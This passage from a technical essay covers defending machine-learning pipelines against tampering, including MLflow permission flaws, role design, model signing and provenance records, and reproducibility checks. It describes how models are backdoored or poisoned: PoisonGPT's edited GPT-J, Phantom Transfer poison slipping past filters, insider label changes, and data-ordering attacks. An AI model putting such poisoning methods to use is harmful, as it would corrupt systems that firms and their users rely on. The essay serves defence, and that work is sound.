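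The same mistake occurred elsewhere in MLflow. *CVE-2026-3198* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes missing entries that let any logged-in user list secrets such as API keys for paid model services. OSV's *GHSA-75cm-x2w3-8mgf* (2026) reports that on some servers running version 3.9.0 or earlier, anyone could reach job-management operations without an account, even with authentication switched on.

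A safer server refuses every operation unless a rule allows it. If a developer forgets a rule, a legitimate user gets an error and reports it. A gap in MLflow's lists blocked nobody, so users had no reason to report it. The payment firm can't redesign MLflow, but it can create an account with no rights, try every operation the server offers, and record which ones succeed. It should repeat this test after each upgrade because new releases add operations.

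The firm can also limit the damage from the next flaw by giving the server fewer rights. In 2023, GitLab advised restricting an MLflow server's cloud credentials to MLflow's own files. The firm could go further and keep production models in a separate bucket that the server can read but not write to. Someone exploiting CVE-2026-2651 could then have overwritten candidate models but not the one in production.

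### Who may do what

The design below gives each person or program only the rights its job requires. Researchers try out new models, the training job produces the nightly candidate, the evaluator tests it, approvers decide whether to promote it, and the serving system loads it.

| Role | Log results | Register versions | Approve | Move the alias | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Own experiments | Test models | No | No | Own test models |
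| Training job | Its own run, until it ends | Nightly candidates | No | No | No |
| Evaluator | Test results | No | No | No | No |
| Approver | No | No | Yes, except own work | Yes, with a second approver | No |
| Serving system | No | No | No | No | No |

The serving system has read-only access. No role in the table can delete a production version, because the firm may need it to roll back a model or investigate an attack. A storage rule can delete old files automatically after a fixed period, such as two years.

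MLflow can't enforce this table with a single registered model. Its three main permissions are READ, EDIT and MANAGE, and MLflow automatically gives MANAGE to whoever creates a model. According to MLflow's list of required permissions, anyone who can update a model can register a version, edit it, tag it, and move it to another stage (an older way to mark a version as being in production). A training job that can register version 213 can therefore also tag it as approved.

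The firm can get around this with two registered models. The training job gets EDIT permission on *fraud-candidates* and no permissions on *fraud-production*. When a candidate passes, the release script copies it to *fraud-production*, which only the script can edit. When it does this, the script should also copy the weights into protected storage, or the new registry entry could still point to the old folder. MLflow 3.10.0 also introduced workspaces, which separate teams' experiments and models on one server. Workspaces make permissions easier to manage, but they all still depend on that server's checks.

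Approvers should use the release script to move the alias, although the table shows them moving it themselves. No individual should have permission to move it directly. The script can then block the move unless the approvals, test results and version all match.

### Short-lived credentials

Programs prove their identity with credentials, such as a secret key. If the training job reads a permanent key from a configuration file, someone who copies the file in March can still use the key in November. The scheduler could instead issue a new credential at 02:00 that works only for that night's run and expires at 04:00. An attacker who steals it at 03:30 has half an hour to use it and gets only the training job's permissions. Short-lived credentials don't protect against malicious code inside the job, which can do its damage before they expire.

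SentinelOne advises firms that ran a vulnerable MLflow version to replace any credentials that an attacker might have used. Firms that use short-lived credentials already replace most of them every night.

Human accounts need an end date too, particularly those of interns and contractors. HPE's *Defining RBACs on MLflow Experiments*, the manual for a product that includes MLflow, warns that deleting a user leaves that user's permissions in place. An administrator has to delete the permissions separately, or the user may regain them if added again later.

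### Immutable versions

A version is immutable if nobody can change its files or its recorded address after registration. To correct version 212, an engineer has to create version 213 and have that tested. The registry can block edits, but the firm also needs a write-once rule on the storage bucket, because CVE-2026-2651 let users change files without changing the registry's records. Many cloud storage services offer such a rule. It should cover the firm's administrators too, because otherwise anyone who takes over an administrator's account can switch it off.

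The drawback is storage. A firm that saves a 40-megabyte fraud model every night uses about 15 gigabytes a year, which costs very little. A developer of large language models may produce files of several hundred gigabytes at every checkpoint and will want to delete most of them soon, so it could apply the rule only to versions that have passed evaluation.

### A second approver

If a model registry requires two people to approve each promotion, one dishonest employee or stolen account cannot promote a harmful model alone. How much this helps depends on whether the second person reviews the change independently. If each approver misses a harmful change one time in five, two independent approvers both miss it one time in 25, but the rate stays close to one in five if the second simply trusts the first.

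The payment firm promotes a new model almost every night, so two people would have to approve about 365 versions a year. Most requests would contain nearly the same figures, and after a few weeks the approvers would probably approve them without reading. It makes more sense to let the release script approve routine releases and require human approval only for changes to the training script, the configuration, the evaluator's tests or the release rules themselves. However, a model poisoned only through its data may then reach production without anyone looking at it.

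Emergencies need a separate rule because the engineer on duty can't wait for a colleague's approval if the new model starts blocking honest customers at 07:00. The script could let one person return *champion* to any production version from the past week and immediately alert the rest of the team. The one-week limit prevents an attacker from using the emergency rule to bring back version 180.

### Logs outside the registry

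Permissions sometimes fail, so the firm also needs a log of who changed what. Each entry should record the account, the time, the item, and its old and new values. Recording the old value lets the firm spot a model alias that someone pointed to another version for an hour and then changed back.

The log should be kept on a separate system with different administrators, because otherwise someone who takes over the registry could erase the evidence. The bucket's access log should go there as well, since direct writes to storage never pass through the registry. SentinelOne recommends that firms search their artifact storage for unauthorised writes, especially multipart uploads, from before they installed the fix for CVE-2026-2651. A firm can do this only if it was already keeping such a log in February.

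### The ByteDance intern

Few cases of insiders tampering with models are public. The best known, which Gan and Ghodsi cite, happened at ByteDance. The company confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said that the intern had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models. It also said that online claims that the sabotage had involved more than 8,000 processors and cost over $10 million were seriously exaggerated. In November 2024, Reuters, citing a Chinese state newspaper, reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

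The case confirms that insiders sabotage training, and that even a junior employee can do enough harm for a company to go to court. It is weaker evidence about poisoning, because ByteDance didn't say how the intern had interfered, and nothing in its statement suggests a backdoor or a replaced file in a registry. The company also had reason to play down the damage.

If ByteDance's account is right, the damage stayed within research, which is what the table of roles is meant to achieve. An intern at the payment firm would have the researcher's rights and could ruin their own experiments, and perhaps those of colleagues who share the same computers or code, but couldn't register a nightly candidate or move *champion*. ByteDance didn't describe its permissions, however, so the case doesn't show that they protected its products.

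### When the insider has permission

An employee who misuses rights that their job requires is much harder to stop. One of the firm's engineers maintains the training script and could add a line that relabels every €417.93 payment as legitimate. The engineer can't release the change alone, but a colleague may overlook one line among several hundred. The training job would then use its own valid credential to register the poisoned model, and every permission check would succeed.

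The analysts who confirm frauds can corrupt the training data without changing any code. If one of them marks 250 stolen-card payments as legitimate, the database accepts the labels because entering labels is the analyst's job. Permission settings can't block only the false labels, but the firm could have a second analyst recheck a sample.

Administrators can change the permissions, but a firm can divide their powers so that whoever runs the registry has no control over the storage bucket or the logs. An attack then takes two dishonest administrators. Dividing powers is harder at a small company, where only one person may understand all three systems.

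The firm also can't stop merchants and cardholders from adding to the training data without closing its business, so a fraudster who poisons the model with real payments never faces a permission check.

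## The case for signing models and recording their origin

Permissions protect a model only inside the systems that enforce them. The payment firm's weights file passes from the training job through the MLflow server, a storage bucket and the network before the serving program loads it, and a flaw at any of these points could let someone swap it. A signature travels with the file, so the serving program can check it just before loading. The firm then has to trust only the job that signed the model and the program that checks the signature, not the systems that handled the file in between.

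CVE-2026-2651, a flaw in MLflow, let ordinary users overwrite other people's models. Suppose a firm signed its models and its serving program checked the signatures before loading them. An attacker could still have used the flaw to replace a model's weights, but the serving program would have refused the new file, even if nobody at the firm had heard of the flaw.

Signatures matter even more for models from outside an organization. A bank that downloads a language model from a public hub (a website that stores and distributes models) does not control the hub's permissions. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model. That is fair as long as users check the signatures, but a dishonest hub could still withhold a new version and supply an old one with a valid signature.

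In 2023, Google proposed extending software-signing tools to models. It compared inspecting a model for planted behaviour to reverse engineering a program to find malware, and concluded that users need to know how the model was made.

### From a folder of files to a signature

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. That June, it published the signature format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as working for models of any type and size.

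Suppose version 212 of the fraud model consists of a weights file, a list of features in the order the model expects them, and a settings file. The signing program computes a digest of each file, or of each piece of a very large file. It then writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its digest.

A single signature covers the whole manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file had its own signature, someone could mix signed files from different versions. For example, an attacker could pair the weights of version 212 with the feature list of version 180, so that the model receives the payment amount in the input meant for the chargeback count. The signatures would all still be valid even though the model's scores would be meaningless.

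Next, the program puts the manifest into an in-toto statement. In-toto is a framework for recording the steps that produce a piece of software. Its statements have a list of subjects, here the files and their digests, and a predicate, which contains the signer's claims about them. The program signs the statement and wraps the statement and signature in an envelope. A bundle around the envelope adds what is needed to check the signature, such as the signer's certificate. The bundle is one small file stored beside the model, and the model's own files stay unchanged.

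The signer can use an ordinary private key, but a thief who copies that key can sign anything until somebody notices. The tool's default is Sigstore, a free signing service that avoids long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool's manual page, a person proves their identity by logging in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. An automated job can use the identity that a platform such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud gives it. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and is valid only long enough to sign one model.

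Sigstore also records the signing in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The bundle contains proof that the entry is in the log. Because the log shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, users can still check the model years later.

The log does not stop a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them, though Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also claims that it does. An insider who can use the company's identity still gets a valid signature, and the company finds out only if someone watches the log for entries in its name, as the manual advises. A public log could also reveal when the payment firm's training job runs, which the firm may not want. It can run a private copy of Sigstore instead, or sign with its own keys without using the log.

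### What the check catches

To verify version 212, the serving program checks the signature on the statement and compares the signer with the expected identity. It then recomputes the digest of every file on disk and compares each one with the manifest. If a single byte of the weights has changed, the digests differ and verification fails. Red Hat demonstrated a failed check by signing one of IBM's Granite models and then deleting a configuration file, which produced the error "Signature mismatch" at the next verification.

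Comparing identities is easy to get wrong. Anyone can change a model and sign the result from their own account, and that signature will be mathematically valid. Whoever verifies the model must therefore specify whose signature to accept, and the tool has no default. IBM tells users of its signed Granite models to require the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com and to name the login provider. The provider matters because another one might give the same name to somebody else.

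| What happens to version 212 | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| One byte of the weights changes | Fails because a digest differs |
| Someone adds or removes a file | Fails because the lists of files differ |
| A stranger alters the model and signs it from their own account | Fails if the checker requires the training job's identity |
| Someone deletes the signature | Nothing to check, so the serving program has to refuse the model |
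| Someone puts back all the files of signed version 180 | Passes unless the checker expects a particular digest |
| Someone takes over the training job's identity and signs an altered model | Passes |

A signature alone can't prevent the return of version 180, because it proves where a model came from but not that it is the current one. The firm can solve this by having its release script sign a short statement containing the digest that *champion* should point to, and having the serving program require both signatures.

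A check at loading time also catches weights that someone overwrote after the evaluator tested them. A small gap remains if the program checks the file on disk and then reads it again to load it, since an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. A 40-megabyte fraud model fits in memory, so the program can read the file once, check those bytes and load the model from them.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 is a better example of signing too late than of a leaked signing key, which is how the coalition's guidance describes it. The attackers inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own certificate.

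### Recording how the model was made

A valid signature on version 212 shows that its files were approved under the training job's identity. The firm's risk officer will also want to know what went into them. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing provenance claims (which name the process and inputs that produced a model) and claims about properties such as test scores.

The registry stores the evaluator's result and the model's weights as separate entries, so someone could attach the result to a different file. A property claim prevents this because the evaluator signs a statement that includes the file's digest, such as "the file with this digest caught 91% of known frauds."

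The in-toto format can carry all these claims, because only the predicate changes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for describing how software was built. SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends in-toto statements in the same kind of envelope that model signing uses. Google proposed applying SLSA to models by treating a training run as a build and the training data as a dependency, like a library that a program needs.

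SLSA's build levels indicate how hard it is to fake a build's provenance record. At level 1, the record exists but may be unsigned and easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record. At level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and prevents the build's own steps from accessing the signing key.

At level 1, the firm's training script could write its own record, so anyone who tampered with the script could also falsify the record. At level 3, a tampered script could still train a bad model, but it couldn't forge the platform's record. That record would name the altered revision of the script, so an investigator could compare that revision with the one colleagues had reviewed.

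In 2023, Google said that existing platforms with SLSA support would be enough for training that doesn't need specialised processors. A fraud model with a few dozen features probably doesn't need them. Google also conceded that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models.

A bill of materials overlaps with provenance but serves a different purpose. It lists a system's components in a machine-readable format, so that when someone discovers a flaw in a library, a firm can search its bills for models that used it. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with software and now have fields for datasets and models. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) notes that these bills are not widely used, partly because maintaining them by hand is a lot of work. It cites a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with bills of materials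 for software.

### A record for version 212

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list the training claims that they think a model should carry. Applied to the fraud model, with invented and shortened digests, they might look like this:

| Claim | Entry for version 212 |
|---|---|
| Data | Snapshot taken at 02:00, 2,000,000 rows, root digest 7c1e |
| Code | Training script and feature code at revision 94ab |
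| Environment | Packaged system image 0d52, exact library versions in list 3f6a |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size and random seed, in file b870 |
| Hardware | Processor type and driver versions |
| Run | Start and end times, digest of the log, digest of each output file |

The training platform signs this record, which identifies the output files by their digests. If someone attached the record to different weights, the digests wouldn't match. The record also doesn't cover a quantized copy, a compressed version of the model, because its bytes are different, so that copy needs its own signature.

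The root digest in the data row comes from a Merkle tree. A program computes a digest for every row of the dataset, then repeatedly combines the digests in pairs and computes a digest of each pair until one digest, the root, is left, so changing any row of the dataset changes the root.

The tree also lets the firm prove that a certain row was in the snapshot without showing the other 1,999,999. The firm hands over the row and the 21 digests that combine with it on the way up to the root. There are 21 because 2^21 is the first power of two above 2,000,000. At 32 bytes each, the digests take 672 bytes. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes such proofs for the documents in a language model's corpus, for use in audits and legal disputes.

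### A gate before production

A record is useful only if some program rejects models that lack a good one. Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate that does this before a model enters training, fine-tuning or production. Besides the training claims, the gate reads release claims about how to use the file safely. These cover the file's name, digest and format, any code it contains, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions it needs when it runs.

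The gate enforces safe file formats, verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans packages and files. If the organisation already monitors running programs, the gate can also use reports of suspicious behaviour, such as unexpected network connections. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons.

In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a format that allows code to run during loading. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so that somebody can convert it to a safer format or obtain a signature. If the quarantined model tries to contact an outside server when the organisation loads it in an isolated environment, the gate blocks it.

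The payment firm could replace its release rule, which is based only on the share of frauds caught, with such a gate. The gate would allow version 212 if the training platform had signed the record, the code revision had been reviewed, and the evaluator had signed a good result for the same digest. It would quarantine the version if the evaluator's statement was missing and block it if a digest didn't match. Version 211 would stay in production in the meantime, so the firm would lose only one night's update to a false alarm.

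Tan and colleagues report no results in their position paper. They plan to measure coverage as the fraction of steps in known attacks that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly, so their planned count of false alarms on harmless models will be just as important. They also acknowledge that the gate's static checks can't fully detect a subtle backdoor.

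### AIBoMGen and the ban on custom code

Vandendriessche and colleagues at Ghent University built a working prototype called AIBoMGen, a training platform that acts as a neutral observer. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, and the platform runs the training in an isolated environment. It then computes digests of all inputs and outputs, writes them into an in-toto record, and produces a signed CycloneDX bill of materials. Anyone with the platform's public key can check both.

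The researchers timed the platform on a computer with an ordinary consumer graphics card. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Epochs | Training time | Time to produce the bill | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 s | 0.39 s | 3.0% |
| 25 | 58.5 s | 0.39 s | 0.7% |
| 100 | 230.8 s | 0.38 s | 0.2% |

The overhead stays flat because more epochs don't make the files larger. These timings therefore don't show how long the platform would need for a model of several hundred gigabytes, where computing the digests takes most of the time. The storage measurements did cover datasets and models of different sizes, and the added storage remained tiny by comparison.

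Engineers can use only the platform's preapproved workflows, not their own training code. So far, these workflows cover classification and regression with the TensorFlow library. Vandendriessche and colleagues argue that an engineer who could run arbitrary code on the training machine could bypass the recording or falsify the bill. They had considered recording ordinary notebooks and pipelines, but engineers could then have taken steps that the platform doesn't observe.

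The restriction is a serious drawback for many developers. The payment firm's model is a classifier on tabular data, which AIBoMGen supports, but the firm would have to give up its own training script. SLSA's level 3 is a compromise, because the firm can run any script while the platform protects the key. The platform accurately records which script ran, but the script might still download extra data that isn't in the record. Blocking the job's network access would prevent that. The researchers suggest that special hardware that can verify the code it runs might one day allow custom scripts.

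AIBoMGen signs everything with a single key, so anyone who stole it could produce convincing bills of materials for any model. The AIBoMGen paper recommends keeping such keys in dedicated security hardware and replacing them regularly.

### What checking costs

Checking a signature takes time mainly because the whole model must be read to compute its digests. In tests by Gan and Ghodsi, computing the digest of GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At that rate, the firm's 40-megabyte fraud model would take about an eighth of a second.

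Larger models take much longer to check. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a 100-gigabyte model can take several minutes. A developer who starts many copies of such a model each day may be tempted to skip the check.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model anyway. It splits the weights into blocks, computes thousands of digests at once and combines them in a Merkle tree. Its fastest version hashed between 11 and 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor (CPU). The gain was smallest for SHA-256, a common hash function, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Signing took another 9 milliseconds, or up to 38 if the signature listed a digest for every layer of the network.

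Datasets are harder to check because training programs shuffle the examples, and an ordinary digest depends on their order. Sentry computes a digest for each example and adds up each supplier's digests, so the order doesn't matter. At the end, it compares each total with the one the supplier signed. On an ordinary processor, checking took 41% of the time needed to load and prepare a set of images and 76% for a set of texts. With Sentry, the shares fell to 13% and 5%. Storing a digest with every example added 6.5% to the size of the image set and 5% to the text set.

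The totals are complete only after the program has read the whole dataset, so the job may already have trained on altered examples when the check fails. The run then has to be discarded, but the failed check shows whose data changed.

### Who signs models now

Adoption has started with companies that publish their own models. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 carries an OpenSSF signature, which made NGC the first major hub to offer signed models at scale. IBM signs its Granite models. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a component that validates signed models on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines.

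Public hubs that host other people's models are further behind. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), published when OpenSSF released its tool, said that nothing on Hugging Face or Kaggle indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its trainers intended. Sigstore has proposed that hubs verify signatures at upload and show the result on the model's page, but Hugging Face doesn't seem to have announced such a check. Publishers can upload a signature file with a model, but users have to know about it and verify it themselves.

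The signatures in use also contain little information about a model's origin. The Coalition's guidance describes three levels of maturity, starting with a signature on the files. At the second level, signatures link a model to the models and datasets it came from. At the third, programs enforce rules based on detailed signed records. OpenSSF's format has space for such details, but its developers describe filling it as future work. As of October 2025, the signing tool's page still listed it as alpha software.

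Sharif's proposal would go furthest. It links signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantized copy and the running system, and signs every answer the model gives. A customer of the payment firm could, in principle, trace a blocked payment back to version 212 and its training snapshot. But anyone who stole the provider's main key could forge the whole chain.

The proposal has no official standing. It is a draft that one person submitted in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. Such drafts expire after six months unless the author renews them. This one was due to expire on 2 October 2026, and no second version seems to have appeared.

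### The PyTorch package of 2022

Two older incidents show what signatures would and wouldn't have stopped. PyTorch is one of the main libraries for building neural networks, and its developers publish a test version every night. In 2022, that version needed a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept in their own package index. That December, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index for Python, and the standard installer installed the PyPI copy instead.

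People who used that program to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. It collected data from their computers, including SSH keys (which give access to other machines), and sent the data to the attacker. Security researchers call this trick dependency confusion. Tan and colleagues plan to test their gate on a reproduction of the attack.

A model signature would not have helped, because the attacker changed a library, not a model. If the payment firm's training job had installed the package, and the package had altered the training as well as stealing keys, the job would have signed the poisoned model with its own genuine identity. The serving program would then have accepted the model.

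A signature check would have stopped the attack if it had accepted only the PyTorch developers' signature. A list of approved digests would also have worked, but only for firms that had drawn it up before 25 December, because a list made on the 26th would have included the malicious file. A bill of materials wouldn't have prevented the installation, but firms could have used it to find which training runs had used the package. The attacker stole SSH keys and would also have got any signing key stored in the same folder, which is an argument for Sigstore's short-lived certificates.

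### The altered model of 2023

In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The model answered most other questions as before. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, with one letter missing, to show how easily people could download a tampered model. It called the demonstration PoisonGPT.

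Google argued that model signatures make such attacks detectable, because a tampered model either fails verification or can be traced to the culprit. This holds for a user who already knows EleutherAI's signing identity and accepts only models signed with it. Mithril Security couldn't have produced EleutherAI's signature, whatever name it chose on the hub.

A less careful user would have had no such protection. Someone who overlooks a missing letter in the group's name may also copy a misspelled identity into the verification command, and the attacker's signature would then pass verification. Tracing that signature may lead only to a throwaway account. Few publishers signed their models in 2023, so the user would probably have found no signature and not been suspicious. Signing would therefore have stopped this attack only if EleutherAI had signed the original and users had rejected unsigned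 copies.

### A true record of poisoned data

The main objection to provenance is that a completely accurate record can describe a dataset that someone poisoned before the first digest was computed, such as the snapshot after the false backfill of 3 September. Vandendriessche and colleagues concede that a malicious dataset in the correct format will pass their platform's checks.

A signed record that includes inspection results can still describe a poisoned dataset. Sharif's example of a training-data record includes the number of documents that a screening method flagged, which is 0. The signature proves that the developer reported this result. An honest developer could also report 0 for a dataset poisoned with Phantom Transfer, because the filters that Draganov and colleagues tested missed nearly all of the poisoned data.

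Supporters reply that the record still identifies who supplied the data and which models were trained on it. Suppose a language-model developer finds that a contractor's fine-tuning examples were poisoned. With signed records, the developer can use the delivery's digest to find every model trained on those examples, instead of suspecting them all. The contractor can't deny having supplied them. The Coalition for Secure AI bases its approach on this kind of accountability, in which users stop trusting anyone found to have signed a false claim.

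The reply is sound but limited, because it depends on somebody discovering the poison first. Until then, the €417.93 payments go through and the records show nothing wrong. It also works best with suppliers who could lose a contract. Nobody signs for a scraped web page, and the firm can use its records to trace a poisoned payment only to a merchant's account, which a thief may have opened under a false name.

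## What must be recorded to reproduce a model

The signed record for version 212 would look the same even if the training script had secretly downloaded extra rows. The firm can test the record by training again from the listed inputs and comparing the two results, but it first has to decide how closely they should match.

### Same bytes, same scores or same conclusion

Researchers who repeat an experiment rarely ask for identical files. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) describes three levels of reproducibility: a repeat may produce the same outcome, support the same analysis of a different outcome, or only lead to the same conclusion. In an example from *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), meeting the first level requires a second image classifier to give every image the same label as the original. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*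 (2024) also accepts an "adequately similar" outcome.

The payment firm can check for tampering by rerunning the training and requiring the same bytes, the same scores within normal variation, or just the same conclusion. If the bytes match, nobody added unrecorded rows, relabelled payments in memory or swapped the weights after training, so any malicious data or code must be among the recorded inputs. A mismatch is evidence of tampering only if reruns match when nobody has tampered.

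Comparing scores can expose large deceptions but miss a small backdoor. If a researcher logged 92% for a design that really catches 85% of known frauds, a rerun will score close to 85%. But suppose the test contains 1,000 known frauds, version 212 caught 910 of them, and reruns without tampering catch between 905 and 915. If a backdoor lets through the test's only payment of €417.93, the count falls to 909, which is within that range.

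Scores for smaller groups of payments don't solve this because they vary even more. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) cites earlier work in which differences in software and hardware alone changed image classifiers' overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and their accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. A dishonest merchant's attack would look much the same, with a normal overall score and a large change for one shop.

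The firm can measure the normal range of scores by retraining the model many times. Coakley and Gundersen ran each of 186 experiments 100 times, changing only the random seed. Unusually bad runs were almost three times as common among forecasting models as among image classifiers, so the firm can't use a range measured on another kind of model. If one training run takes 70 minutes, 100 runs take about five days on one machine. Even when the firm knows the normal range, a single unusual score is weak evidence of an attack.

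The weakest standard requires only that a rerun support the same decision, such as promoting version 212 because it catches at least as many frauds as version 211. This can expose an improvement that nobody can repeat, but a backdoored model may pass as easily as a clean one. Chance can also reverse the decision. In one comparison that Coakley and Gundersen cite, changing the seed affected a forecasting model's performance more than switching to a competing model did. A dishonest researcher could therefore try different seeds until the design they favour performs best.

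### Why the same code and data give different weights

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the rows in random order. A program generates this randomness from a starting number called the seed, and different seeds lead to different models. Recording the seed may not be enough. An ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences from the same seed, according to *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders can check every step.

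Row order can change even when the seed stays the same. Training programs often divide the rows among several machines, so adding a machine changes which rows end up in the same batch. Each batch adjusts the weights that the next one starts from, so runs with different numbers of machines end up with different weights.

The order of additions matters too, because computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, 23 of them stored and one implied. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. The number 16,777,217 lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it down to 16,777,216. The same three numbers therefore give two different sums:

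(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and some operations add each thread's result as it arrives. The order of addition, and therefore the rounding, can vary from run to run on the same machine. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites research that traced most of this variation in PyTorch to two operations, scatter_reduce and index_add. The differences in a single result were at most about five millionths.

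Tiny differences like these can grow during training. In another study that Coakley and Gundersen cite, changing one weight by the smallest possible amount led to substantial differences in the final model's performance. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained image classifiers with the same initial weights and the same batches every time. This reduced the spread in test accuracy by only about a quarter, and they attribute the remaining spread to the GPU.

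Two builds of the same software library can also give different results because of rounding. Many processors can compute a × b + c in one step and round once, or in two steps and round twice. For example, in decimal arithmetic with three significant digits, computing 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 in one step gives 0.00880. In two steps, the product 5.6088 is first rounded to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, may use a different method in each build.

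The hardware can make a difference even when the calculation is the same. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, ran one small calculation on two NVIDIA GPUs:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. The A100 gave 0.0020, and the L40S gave 0.

Many machine-learning libraries offer a deterministic mode that gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, but Donaghy and colleagues warn that the result may differ on other hardware. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different types of GPU can be about equally accurate yet make very different predictions.

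Deterministic operations are also slower. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), a small network took 0.48 seconds to train with them and 0.18 seconds without. Kernel Contracts cites a speed loss of up to 37.9% for one part of language-model training. Some large developers evidently accept some loss of speed, since *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the software that trained DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic end to end. Getting identical bytes on different types of hardware slows training much more, and Donaghy and colleagues' training ran about five times slower than optimized PyTorch.

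### What a rerun needs

The digests in version 212's signed record let an auditor check the input files but not recreate them, so the firm also has to keep the files. A rerun needs the following:

| Item | What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Data snapshot | All 2,000,000 joined rows | Later disputes and backfills change labels and features |
| Feature code | The revision that computed each feature, and its source records | Without them, an auditor can repeat the training but not check the feature values |
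| Training code and settings | The script and configuration file | A different learning rate gives different weights |
| Row order | The shuffling rule, or the row IDs in each batch | The same rows in another order give different weights |
| Seeds | Every seed and the generator that used it | They determine the initial weights and other random choices |
| Container | The packaged system and its digest | Another library version may round differently |
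| Hardware | Processor type, drivers, and how machines shared the work | Each can change the order or rounding of sums |
| Optimizer state | The values saved with each checkpoint | A resumed run needs them to take the same next step |

A container packages a program with its libraries so that the same software runs on any suitable machine. The firm should record the container's digest because a name such as "stable" can point to a new container next month, just as *champion* can point to a new model. The container doesn't include the GPU and normally leaves out its driver, so the firm has to record both separately.

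The record should include the number of machines, even if the software adds numbers in a fixed order. *CertiSum* (2026) notes that such systems give identical results only if the order of their sums stays fixed, and splitting the work differently changes that order. Row order can also depend on the number of machines. Donaghy and colleagues prevent this by computing one row sequence for the whole dataset from the seed and the list of data files, then dividing it among the machines.

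The optimizer is the part of the training program that uses the model's errors to change its weights. Many optimizers also use earlier changes to calculate the next one. Suppose an optimizer moves a weight by 0.9 times its previous movement plus a new correction. If the previous movement was 0.010 and the correction is 0.002, the weight moves by 0.011. An auditor who restarts from a checkpoint without the previous movement would move it by only 0.002. The payment firm trains from scratch each night, so it needs a record of the previous movements only if a run was interrupted or an auditor wants to replay part of it.

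Before relying on any of this, the firm should train one night's model twice and compare the digests. Coakley and Gundersen ran a similar check by repeating one pass through the data with the same seeds on different machines in their cluster. If two untampered runs don't match, something is missing from the record or the software isn't deterministic.

### Row order as an attack

An attacker can damage a model by changing the order of its training rows, without altering any data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) studied this attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting a model's weights after each small batch of rows, relies on random batches that roughly represent the whole dataset. The attacker controls a component that delivers the rows, such as the storage system or the sampling program, and decides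 which rows arrive together.

The attacker doesn't need to see the model. During the first pass through the data, the attacker trains a small stand-in model on the same batches, then ranks the rows by how badly the stand-in predicts them. From the second pass on, the attacker delivers the rows in an order based on that ranking, such as easiest to hardest.

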